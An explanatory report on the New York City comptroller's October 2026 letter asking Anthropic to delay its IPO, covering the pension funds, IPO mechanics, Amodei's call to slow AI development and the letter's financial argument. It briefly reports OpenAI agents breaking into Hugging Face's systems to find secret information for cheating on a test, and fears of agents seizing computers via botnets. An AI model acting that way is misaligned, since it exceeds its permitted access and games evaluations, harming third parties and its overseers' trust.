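# The New York City comptroller's October 2026 letter asking Anthropic to pause its IPO

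## The comptroller, the pension funds and how a company goes public

On October 14, 2026, Mark Levine, the comptroller of New York City, wrote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic. He asked Amodei to pause Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, until the company had openly addressed the AI risks it had itself described. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reported the request the next day. The city's five public pension funds then held about $7 million of Anthropic through private-equity funds. Anthropic opened talks with Levine and went ahead with the sale, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

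Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and for programming and office work. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of those directors. Law360 noted in *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* that the IPO planned at the time of the letter could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

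### The comptroller's office

The comptroller is New York City's chief financial officer. Under *Chapter 5* of the New York City Charter, voters elect the comptroller at the same time as the mayor and for the same term, which is four years. The mayor cannot dismiss the comptroller; only the governor of New York State can, on charges and after a hearing, according to the entry *Comptroller* in the city's official directory.

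The office was not always this independent. The city council chose the comptroller when the office was created in 1801, and an 1873 charter gave that choice to the mayor for some years, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Office History*. Today, much of the office's work is checking on the mayor's administration. Its staff of about 800 audits every city agency at least once every four years, reviews city contracts, settles legal claims and examines the mayor's budget, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Duties Of The Comptroller*. The comptroller also sells the city's bonds together with the mayor's budget office.

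Levine took office on January 1, 2026. In his first-day *Letter to New Yorkers from New York City Comptroller Mark D. Levine* (2026), he made affordable housing his top priority and promised to invest some pension money in it. He did not mention AI companies, and he discussed new technology only as something city agencies should adopt while protecting against its dangers.

### The pension funds and their boards

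Levine was connected to Anthropic through the pension funds. *NYC Comptroller Levine and Pension Trustees Announce Robust 13% Pension Aggregate Return* (2026) reports that the funds held $326.3 billion on June 30, 2026, for more than 750,000 current and retired public servants. Together they were the third-largest public pension system in the United States. The total moves with the markets and was about $330 billion at the end of August, the figure BFM Bourse used in its report on the letter, *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais*.

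The money comes from members' contributions, from the city and other employers, and from investment earnings. Members are legally entitled to their pensions, so the city has to make up most of the difference when investments earn less than expected, and it pays less when they earn more. In the fiscal year ending in June 2026, the pension funds earned 13%, against a target of 7%, and the comptroller's office estimated that this would cut the city's required payments by $6.3 billion over five years. As the city's chief financial officer, the comptroller therefore has a reason to worry about large investment losses even when they do not threaten anyone's pension.

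Each of the five funds is financially independent and has its own board of trustees, a mixture of elected officials, appointees and union representatives.

| Fund | Members | Trustees besides the comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' Retirement System | Teaching staff of the public schools and of some charter schools | Mayor's appointees, the chair of the city's school board, three members from the teachers' union |
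| Employees' Retirement System | City employees whom none of the other funds covers | Mayor's representative, public advocate, five borough presidents, heads of three unions |
| Police Pension Fund | Full-time uniformed police | Mayor's representative, police and finance commissioners, officers of five police unions |
| Fire Pension Fund | Full-time uniformed firefighters | Mayor's representative, fire and finance commissioners, officers of three unions |
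| Board of Education Retirement System | School employees other than teachers | Members of the city's school board, the schools chancellor, two elected employees |

The comptroller has three roles in the pension funds, with different amounts of power. By law he is custodian of the assets, responsible for keeping them safe. He is investment adviser to all five funds, but only because their boards have delegated that job to him, according to the office's overview, *Pension / Investment Management*. He is also a trustee on each board, though the city's own pages conflict on this. The office's *Financial Matters* gives the number of boards as four, and the city directory names four, leaving out the Board of Education system. But that system's current *Board of Trustees* page lists Levine, with a deputy who can sit in for him, and the office's description of the comptroller's duties also puts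 him on all five boards.

The boards make the investment decisions. Each board decides how much of its fund goes into shares, bonds, property and other assets, after hearing from the comptroller's Bureau of Asset Management, the city's actuary and its own consultants. Outside investment managers carry out most of the boards' instructions, according to the comptroller's answers to common questions. Levine has one of the eleven seats on the Employees' Retirement System's *Board of Trustees* and one of 28 at the Board of Education system.

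In June 2026 the pension funds began looking for firms to run their index portfolios, which hold all the shares in a published index instead of picking among them. The comptroller's office managed the search, while each board kept the final choice of firms, according to *NYC Comptroller Levine and Pension Boards Announce Search for Asset Managers* (2026). In the autumn Levine called for more private investment in climate projects, and his staff planned to bring $5 billion of opportunities to three of the boards, the New York City Comptroller announced. Levine could recommend these investments but could not commit the money alone. AFP's headline is therefore imprecise in attributing the Anthropic request to a "pension fund". The letter came from the comptroller, who advises the pension funds and has a vote on their boards but does not control them.

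Most of the portfolio is in assets that trade on public markets. Public shares made up 43% of it in June 2026. Private equity, which covers stakes in unlisted companies, was $28.3 billion, or 8.7%, according to *New York City Pension Funds' Returns for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Where the pension funds own listed shares, the comptroller's office can influence the company by voting those shares at annual meetings, talking to management and filing shareholder proposals. In the autumn of 2026 Levine, acting for four of the funds, joined the New York State comptroller and an investment fund in a shareholder proposal asking Starbucks's directors to restore a board committee that had overseen labor relations. He had no comparable route at Anthropic, because the company was unlisted and outside managers ran the investment vehicles that held the pension funds' stake.

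### How an IPO works

A private company raises money from investors it chooses and can keep its accounts private. To sell shares to the public in the United States, it must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The company hires underwriters, the banks that will price and sell the shares, and works with them and its lawyers to write a registration document called Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which covers the company's finances, business and governance, and the risks to investors.

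A company usually submits the first draft of its registration statement to the SEC confidentially. SEC staff reply with questions and demands for clearer or fuller statements, and the company answers and revises the draft, often several times. Confidential filing lets the company do this without showing competitors its accounts, and lets it drop the plan quietly if markets worsen. Anthropic filed confidentially, and the news was public by early June 2026, when The Executive Brief published *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

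The company must publish the prospectus before it can market the shares widely. This gives most outsiders their first full look at the audited accounts, the terms on which founders and early investors hold their shares, and the company's own description of its risks. The SEC's review continues after publication, so the company often files amended versions.

The next step is the roadshow, a week or two in which executives and underwriters present the company to pension funds, mutual funds and other large buyers, normally with a provisional price range. The underwriters collect orders, recording how many shares each investor would take and at what price. Anthropic's roadshow was likely to start in the week of November 9, with a listing in the middle of the month, before Thanksgiving, according to a Bloomberg report that the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 cited in *Anthropic IPO丨紐約市主計長促其暫停推進*. Levine's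 letter reached Amodei less than four weeks before the roadshow was expected to start.

The company and the underwriters usually settle on one price the evening before trading begins, based on the orders they have received. By then the SEC has declared the registration effective, which legally permits the sale. The underwriters then divide the shares among the buyers. Until the price is set, a company can decide on its own to postpone or withdraw the offering, and companies do so fairly often when demand is weak.

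On the first day of trading, the exchange matches buy and sell orders to find an opening price, which can be far from the IPO price set the night before. The company receives the IPO price less the underwriters' fee, and nothing from later trades between investors. Employees and early investors have usually agreed not to sell for some months. Once public, the company must publish quarterly accounts and promptly disclose important events, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares. A request to pause an IPO has to succeed before the shares are priced, because a company cannot easily take back shares that thousands of investors have bought.

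### The limits of the comptroller's request

When a company goes public, the SEC examines whether it has disclosed what investors need to know, as the Securities Act of 1933 requires. The SEC does not rule on whether the shares are a good investment or whether the business is good for the world, and nobody else in the process has the job of deciding whether the company's products are safe. Every prospectus must carry a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and it is a crime to tell buyers otherwise. The SEC can halt an offering if the registration document is false or misleading on an important point, and investors who lose money because of such a statement can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters. A developer of advanced AI therefore has strong legal reasons to describe the dangers of its technology plainly, but securities law does not require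 it to reduce them. Levine asked for more than the law requires, because he wanted Anthropic to deal with the risks before the sale and not merely disclose them.

Some state regulators once had a wider power, called merit review, to keep an offering out of the state for being too risky or too expensive. Massachusetts used it in 1980 to keep individual investors there from buying into Apple's IPO. In 1996 Congress ended merit review for shares that trade on the main national exchanges, though states can still pursue fraud.

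A city comptroller has never had the power to order a company in another state to put off its IPO. Section 93 of the city charter covers the city's accounts, audits, contracts, legal claims and trust funds, and contains nothing about private companies selling shares. Its broadest clause allows the comptroller to investigate anything that affects the city's finances and to question witnesses under oath. Even on a generous reading, that is only a power to gather information.

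Corporate law gave the pension funds little more recourse. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the public mission against profit. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a $2 trillion valuation, that is $40 billion, several thousand times the pension funds' indirect holding. Once a company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The listing that Levine wanted to delay would therefore also allow an ordinary pension fund to bring this kind of lawsuit.

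## What led to the letter, May to early October 2026

Levine had defended the rights of small shareholders before. In May 2026, he objected to the terms on which Elon Musk planned to take SpaceX public. A week later, his office published a study of how AI could affect New York City's finances. Over the following months, Anthropic prepared its IPO while Amodei called with growing urgency for slower AI development.

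### The letter to SpaceX

SpaceX is Musk's rocket and satellite company. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, which develops the Grok AI models. SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on April 1, and the press soon reported how Musk planned to govern the company. Levine sent Musk and two other executives a letter written with Thomas DiNapoli, the comptroller of New York State, and Marcie Frost, the chief executive of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. They dated the letter May 13 and released it the next day. Their funds together held more than $1 trillion.

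Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, objected first to the voting rights. Shares held by Musk and a few insiders would carry ten votes each and the public's shares one, giving Musk about 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity. Only holders of the ten-vote shares could remove him as chief executive or chair, so nobody could dismiss him without his own vote. Shareholders would have to take federal securities claims to private arbitration and could not join a class action. SpaceX had also reincorporated in Texas, where a listed company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue directors on the company's behalf. The xAI merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and 3% of that is $37.5 billion.

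The three asked SpaceX for six changes. They wanted one vote per share, or an end to the super-voting shares within seven years. They wanted Musk to give up his veto over his own removal, and the board to have a majority of independent directors and a chair who was not also the chief executive. They also asked SpaceX to drop mandatory arbitration and the 3% rule, and to let independent directors and outside shareholders approve large deals with Musk's other companies. In a statement released with the letter, Levine spoke of "many glaring governance red flags" (NYC Comptroller, 2026).

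They also explained that pension funds could not simply decline to buy SpaceX shares, because the funds keep much of their money in index portfolios and would own the shares as soon as the main indexes included them.

In June, Levine told Bloomberg (2026) that SpaceX had published its registration statement on May 20 and never answered the letter from him, DiNapoli and Frost. He ruled out a quick blacklisting because the pension funds had only ever excluded whole sectors, and said he would push for better governance as a shareholder. On June 9, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, again urged SpaceX to sell a single class of voting stock. Citing the company's amended filing of June 3, it said the super-voting shares secured 85.1% control, rising to 88.4%. The Maryland Comptroller (2026) announced that officials from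 Connecticut, Maryland and Washington State had joined that appeal. SpaceX had made no change to the super-voting shares by the June filing, and it went on to list.

Musk could have met all six requests by rewriting SpaceX's governing documents, and Levine did not ask him to delay the IPO. Levine later asked Amodei to postpone Anthropic's IPO until the company had dealt with the risks. That is harder to verify than a change to a voting rule, because experts disagree on how to judge whether a company has adequately dealt with the risk of losing control of an AI model. The SpaceX letter also contained no request about AI safety, although SpaceX owned the AI developer xAI. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost mentioned xAI only as another claim on Musk's time and as an example of a deal between his companies.

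### The study of AI and the city's finances

Levine addressed AI directly on May 21 in NYC Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026). His economists ran four national scenarios from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics through their own models of the city's economy. They added a fifth scenario with heavier losses of office jobs and assigned a probability to each of the five. According to City & State's *Levine*, Levine told reporters that Moody's had set its probabilities by averaging the estimates of its seven authors and Anthropic's Claude. His office then moved five percentage points of probability from the baseline to the new scenario because AI investment and the use of computing power had grown so fast since the start of the year.

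| Scenario | Probability | Private-sector jobs in the city, against the baseline | City tax revenue through fiscal 2030, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy (baseline) | 35% | – | – |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | 135,000 fewer at the low point in 2027 | $9 billion less |
| Job Replacement | 20% | 96,000 fewer by 2030 | $5.5 billion less |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | 28,000 more by the end of 2030 | $8 billion more |
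| AI Shockwave | 5% | 259,000 fewer in early 2029 | $14 billion less |

The tax figures cover the taxes that respond quickly to the economy, on income, business profits, sales and property deals. These taxes bring in about half of the city's tax revenue.

In the AI Falls Flat scenario, investors conclude that companies have spent too much on data centers for the revenue AI brings in. Share prices fall by almost 35% and the country has a short recession. The city loses 52,500 private-sector jobs in the first year, and its tax revenue drops by $3.4 billion in fiscal 2027. Most of the damage is gone by 2030.

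The AI Shockwave scenario takes longer to arrive and does more harm. AI replaces routine work in finance, law, customer service and administration faster than other employers can hire the people who lose their jobs. The city loses 111,000 private-sector jobs in 2027, nearly three in five of them in office industries. Wages across the city do not grow in 2028, and the tax shortfall reaches $5 billion in fiscal 2029.

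Levine used these figures to argue for a larger rainy-day fund, equal to 16% of annual tax revenue, or $13.5 billion. The fund then held about $2 billion. Even with a trust for retirees' health care that the city has drawn on in past downturns, its reserves came to only 8.5% of tax revenue. Levine had proposed the 16% target in April, based on how much revenue the city lost in earlier recessions, not on the AI scenarios. The Shockwave's $14 billion shortfall happened to be close to the $13.5 billion target. Weighted by their probabilities, the five scenarios give an average loss of only about $3 billion. The case for the larger fund therefore depends on wanting insurance against the bad outcomes, not on expecting them.

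All five scenarios are economic. In his introduction, Levine listed cyberattacks, mass surveillance and "AI itself going rogue" among the dangers, but his economists did not estimate the cost of any of them. The bad outcome they considered most likely was that AI would disappoint investors, whereas in October Levine was worried about AI too powerful for its developers to control. Anthropic appears in the study as an example of rapid growth, a source of data on AI use, and the expected tenant of a Manhattan office building.

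Two of the study's plans were early steps toward the October letter. Levine wrote that the city had to make its pension system robust against market turbulence caused by AI, and should use its power as a shareholder to make companies adopt responsible AI policies. He promised proposals on both within months. He also called for national safety rules for the most powerful AI systems and said the federal government was failing to provide any. He had not discussed AI companies in his first letter to New Yorkers in January, so his interest in the subject had grown quickly.

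### Anthropic files for an IPO

On May 28, a week after the study came out, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its valuation had been $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026). On June 1, Anthropic said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It said this gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, and that the timing would depend on market conditions and other factors. Global News' *AI giant Anthropic files for IPO in U.S. markets* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not disclose the size or terms of the offering.

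Two days later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had picked Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead the IPO, with JPMorgan Chase also involved. Its unnamed sources thought the offering could come as soon as October. The two lead banks were already helping OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival and the maker of ChatGPT, with a draft prospectus.

Anthropic continued preparing for its IPO through the summer, despite a dispute in June with the US government over the Claude Fable 5 model. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the dispute as a new risk for investors. By late August, the press expected Anthropic to tell investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue.

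### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei was also asking governments for more oversight of companies like his. In June he published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released a proposal for regulating frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. The Decoder reported that the company called for binding audits of these models. Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that had gone, in four years, from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

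Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

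His other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents had been looking for secret information to help them cheat on a test. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

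Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would come from a group such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and offered the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

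In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law prevented this. The third step was an understanding with authoritarian states, especially China. Amodei thought a ban on a few clearly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most achievable part. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

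Amodei wrote that pacing meant companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders should confirm they had done so. It did not mean halting the training of models or technical progress. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he thought spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. In a CBS News interview at about the same time, he called the speed of AI's growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

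The one step Anthropic took alone does not slow development. Evaluators can verify that a company is keeping to a slower pace, but that pace was to come from agreements with competitors and governments. Anthropic had already argued against pausing by itself, saying that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider public deliberation that was missing. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeated the remark from the newsletter The Deep View and doubted that Amodei's measures matched the danger he described. Anthropic set itself a waiting period only on November 30, after its listing, when Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

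Levine's letter relied on Amodei's essay, but pausing the IPO would not by itself pause AI development. Anthropic could have postponed the share sale and kept training models at full speed with private investors' money, or gone public and slowed development. The two are still connected, because an IPO raises money for more computing power and adds shareholders who expect growth. Amodei had written that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make the risks worse.

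### Support from rivals and the antitrust suit

Amodei's competitors backed him within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Altman called the plan for independent evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed in public. But President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

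On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less, and asked to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs said most of the coordination happened on September 12, the day of the essay and the replies. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a worldwide effort.

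US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but it allows each of them to reach the same decision separately. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that a few public posts amounted to an agreement. Amodei had anticipated this difficulty in the essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start safety work. The plaintiffs' lawyers could use that reply against him if the work involved coordination with rivals.

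The plaintiffs opposed "collective restraint" in place of each company's own responsibility, but did not object to a company slowing down on its own. So the suit gave Anthropic a reason to be wary of joint promises about the pace of AI, but no reason to refuse Levine, since a company can postpone its IPO without making an agreement with a competitor.

### The IPO slips to November

Amodei's essay soon drew the criticism that Levine would take up a month later. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology writer Dave Karpf did not dispute Amodei's warning about commercial incentives, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it complained of and was preparing an IPO. In his newsletter on the same day, September 17, Karpf wrote that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejected the comparison of METR to bank supervisors,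 who have influence because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, while METR has no such power over Anthropic. SOC Investment Group, a US shareholder-advocacy group, also asked in a letter that month for the IPO to be delayed.

ABC News reported on September 16 that OpenAI had decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That decision, by a rival with the same lead banks as Anthropic, weakens any claim that a delay was commercially unrealistic. It does not show that waiting was equally easy for both companies, since their finances and capital needs differed.

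Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, but later than its bankers had first planned. In June, Bloomberg's sources had mentioned an October launch, but by mid-October investors expected the roadshow and listing in November. The prospectus stayed confidential until late October, when PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported the public filing. When Levine wrote to Amodei on October 14, outside investors could read Amodei's essays about the dangers of AI but had not yet seen the company's formal account of those dangers.

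## The letter of October 14 and its argument

Levine sent his letter to Amodei on Wednesday, October 14, and described it the next day in an interview with CNBC. His office had announced the SpaceX letter in a press release in May, but NYC Comptroller's *Newsroom* lists no release about Anthropic, and none of any kind between September 30 and October 22. The account of the letter's wording below therefore relies on press reports, which mostly summarize it.

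### What Levine asked for

信報財經新聞, summarizing the CNBC interview, reported that Levine had asked Anthropic to pause the IPO until it responded fully and transparently to the safety, governance and development concerns it had itself raised. Levine wrote that Anthropic should focus on addressing those risks instead of pressing ahead with the IPO.

Levine based the request on Amodei's own call for slower development. He argued that if the dangers justified caution about the pace of innovation, they also justified caution about the timing of the IPO. He added that investors would have to assess the same issues, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter.

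The appeal to consistency depends on the premise that selling shares makes it harder for AI companies to slow down. Without that premise, a person can want the companies to develop new models more slowly and still see no harm in their selling shares. Amodei's warning about commercial incentives supplied part of the premise, and Karpf had already made the same criticism in September. Levine could make it with more authority because he advised pension funds that would probably end up owning the shares.

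Reporters described the condition for ending the pause differently. In the summary of the CNBC interview, Anthropic had to respond to the concerns. Law360 wrote that the company should "first resolve" them, and 东方财富网 wrote that the risks had to be under better control. Anthropic could have responded within weeks by publishing a detailed document, but resolving the concerns would have taken far longer because nobody yet has a reliable method for keeping control of much more capable models. These versions may all come from one verb in the original, such as "address", which can mean either answering a concern or removing its cause.

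None of these reports mentions a deadline, a measurable test, or a person who would decide whether Anthropic had done enough. Anthropic argued in a June paper, quoted by The Executive Brief, that a credible pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Levine's request, as reported, specified only a trigger, the planned IPO of a company that had warned of grave risks from its own technology.

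*纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (金融界, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given METR employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. Levine's condition, as reported, was too loosely worded to tell how much of it this step had met. He could have asked for something outsiders could check, such as a first METR assessment published before the underwriters priced the shares, or a statement from Anthropic of who inside the company can stop a model's release. A loose condition can help open a negotiation because it gives both sides flexibility, but it also lets a company take a modest step and call the matter settled.

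### What he said about each risk

Levine raised concerns about safety, cyberattacks, misuse, governance and the pace of development. 方 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* that he said the company had not adequately dealt with "unprecedented risks" (translated).

Levine's main safety concern was that a company could lose control of its AI, 金融界 reported. To support this, he cited an Anthropic report on how autonomous models, which act without a person directing each step, might damage code, help with fraud and manipulate information, according to 方. 方 did not name the report and compiled the article from other outlets' coverage, so this is second-hand evidence of what Levine cited. It does fit the rest of his approach, because an investor who quotes a company's own findings needs to show only that the company has acknowledged the danger, not that the danger exists.

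Two of the three examples are hard to classify. A criminal who gets a model to write fraudulent emails is misusing it, and the company can respond with better filters and by closing accounts. Closing a customer's account does not help if a model deceives people to reach a goal of its own, because the company has then lost control of the model. Levine raised both loss of control and misuse of AI tools, but the reports do not show that he separated them or asked for different remedies.

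Cyberattacks receive the least attention in the press coverage. AFP wrote that the comptroller cited growing concerns about "safety and security", and damage to code is the only listed item that resembles an attack on computer systems. Readers in October would have remembered a recent example, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei had discussed in his essay.

金融界 reported that Levine thought Anthropic should prioritize building governance arrangements that matched the risks of AI. The reports differ on what he meant by "governance". 方 wrote of corporate governance, which covers shareholders' votes, the board and the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Law360 wrote of "the technology's governance", which would cover the rules for testing, releasing and shutting down a model. The coverage contains no list of exact demands like the one in the SpaceX letter.

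Levine came closest to Amodei's position on the pace of development, which both thought was too fast for the available safeguards. Amodei had proposed evaluators and agreements, and Levine added a step that Anthropic could take alone.

### The argument from the share price

As a pension trustee, Levine has a duty to the funds' members, so he needed a financial reason to write to a company about AI safety. The reason he gave publicly, according to 金融界, was that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could severely hurt Anthropic's share price.

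1. Anthropic has said that its technology could cause catastrophic harm.
2. If that happened after the listing, the share price would fall sharply.
3. By then, the pension funds would own the shares without having chosen them. A spokesperson for the comptroller's office said the funds would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined the indexes they follow, which include the Russell 3000, 东方财富网 reported.
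4. Public employees' retirement money would therefore suffer a loss that the company had foreseen.
5. Anthropic should deal with the risk before it passes part of it to the public.

The first step comes from Anthropic, and Levine and his office stated the second and third publicly. The fourth follows from these three but needs correcting, because retirees would bear little of the loss themselves. The city has to make up most of any shortfall, so the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers and on the services the city pays for. Levine therefore has a reason to object as the city's chief financial officer as well as a trustee.

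The word "foreseen" also matters legally. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but they usually have no claim if the company accurately described the risk that later caused their loss. A full and honest warning therefore protects Anthropic and its underwriters, and leaves the loss with whoever owns the shares at the time. An investor who chose the shares after reading the warning has little reason to complain, but an index fund holds them without having made that choice.

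The fifth step is the weak one, because every company that goes public has real risks that its shareholders will bear. Airlines and drug makers sell shares even though an accident or a dangerous side effect could ruin them. Investors accept that risk in exchange for a price that reflects it, and they are worse off only if the price is too high for the risk.

### A worked example

An example shows how much this could matter. All its figures are invented, including the probabilities, which nobody knows.

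Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion if investors could rule out a catastrophic incident. Suppose also that the true chance of one is 5%, and that it would wipe out 60% of the company's value. The expected loss is the product of the three numbers:

5% × 60% × $1.5 trillion = $45 billion

The shares should then sell at a price that values the company at $1.455 trillion. But if buyers think the chance is only 1%, they subtract 1% × 60% × $1.5 trillion, or $9 billion, and value the company at $1.491 trillion. They overpay by $36 billion.

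The result depends on the gap between the true chance and the buyers' estimate, as other invented figures show.

| True chance of an incident | Chance that buyers assume | Error in the company's valuation | As a share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $36 billion too high | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% | None | – |
| 5% | 8% | $27 billion too low | 1.8% |
| 20% | 1% | $171 billion too high | 11.4% |

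The $36 billion applies to the whole company, and an IPO sells only a small part of it. If Anthropic sold 5% of its shares, for about $75 billion, the IPO buyers would together overpay by about $1.8 billion. Investors who bought later, including index funds, would also overpay for as long as the shares stayed overpriced.

An error of 2.4% is also small for an IPO, because the price often moves much more than that on the first day of trading. Levine's financial argument is strong only if the true chance is far higher than buyers think, as in the last row of the table, or if the damage would be almost total.

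Some evidence suggests that buyers were not careless in the autumn of 2026. Aloke Gupte, who helps run Citigroup's global share-offerings business, said investors had become more selective in valuing and buying shares, 方 reported. Levine said institutional investors were giving more weight to safety, governance and compliance when they decided what to buy. If he was right, large investors were already less likely to ignore the danger, which weakens his case that the public would overpay. In June, Roytburg had told investors to consider that the government could shut Anthropic's models down. Careful buyers can still misjudge the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones from which to estimate it.

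Two remedies follow from the example. Anthropic could disclose enough to move buyers' estimate from 1% to 5%, which would lower the valuation by $36 billion and give buyers a fair price for a risky share. Or the underwriters could set a lower price. Taken alone, the share-price argument supports either remedy, and neither requires a delay beyond the time investors need to read and understand the new information.

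### What more a delay would need

A delay has to achieve something that disclosure and a lower price cannot. Most simply, the danger could pass before the public owns the shares, but waiting does little if the risk is spread over many years. Using the same invented figures, if the 5% chance were spread evenly over five years, a six-month delay would spare public investors half a percentage point of that risk, or $4.5 billion in expected losses. If the whole 5% were spread evenly over the next twelve months, the same delay would spare them $22.5 billion. Amodei's essay gives some support to the second assumption, since he feared that AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. But he expected models to keep getting more capable, so there was no reason to think the danger would have passed a year later. An incident during the delay would also hurt Anthropic's existing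 investors, including the pension funds through their private-equity exposure.

Waiting is worth more if the company uses the time to become safer. If six months of extra work cut the chance of an incident from 5% to 2.5%, the expected loss would fall from $45 billion to $22.5 billion, for private and public investors alike. To justify a delay this way, Levine would have to show that Anthropic would do the extra work only if it postponed the IPO. That is plausible for work that needs the attention of senior executives, who spend weeks on a roadshow, but less plausible for most safety research, because the researchers are not involved in selling the shares.

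A pause could also give outside evaluators time to learn more. METR had only just received its new access to Anthropic when Levine wrote, and an assessment after some months might have given investors information that Anthropic itself did not have and so could not disclose in a prospectus. Of the possible grounds for a delay, this one best fits Levine's request for transparency, and it suggests that the pause could naturally end when the evaluators report.

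The strongest reason to act before the listing may be that going public is hard to reverse. Once Anthropic has thousands of public shareholders who expect growth every quarter, its directors may find it harder to hold back a profitable model. Its status as a public benefit corporation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust give the directors some protection, but in October 2026 nobody knew whether that protection would hold if the share price fell. An investor who doubted that it would hold had good reason to want stronger safeguards before the listing.

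A broader version of the argument covers the pension funds' whole portfolio. The funds own shares in almost every large listed company, so they would lose money in an AI catastrophe that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, even if they owned no Anthropic shares. For a diversified investor, that loss may be larger than the loss on Anthropic shares. But the funds would suffer it whether or not Anthropic was listed, so this version supports slowing AI development, and it supports delaying the IPO only if the IPO would speed up that development.

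### Objections to pausing the IPO

Where no critic is named, the objection is the author's own.

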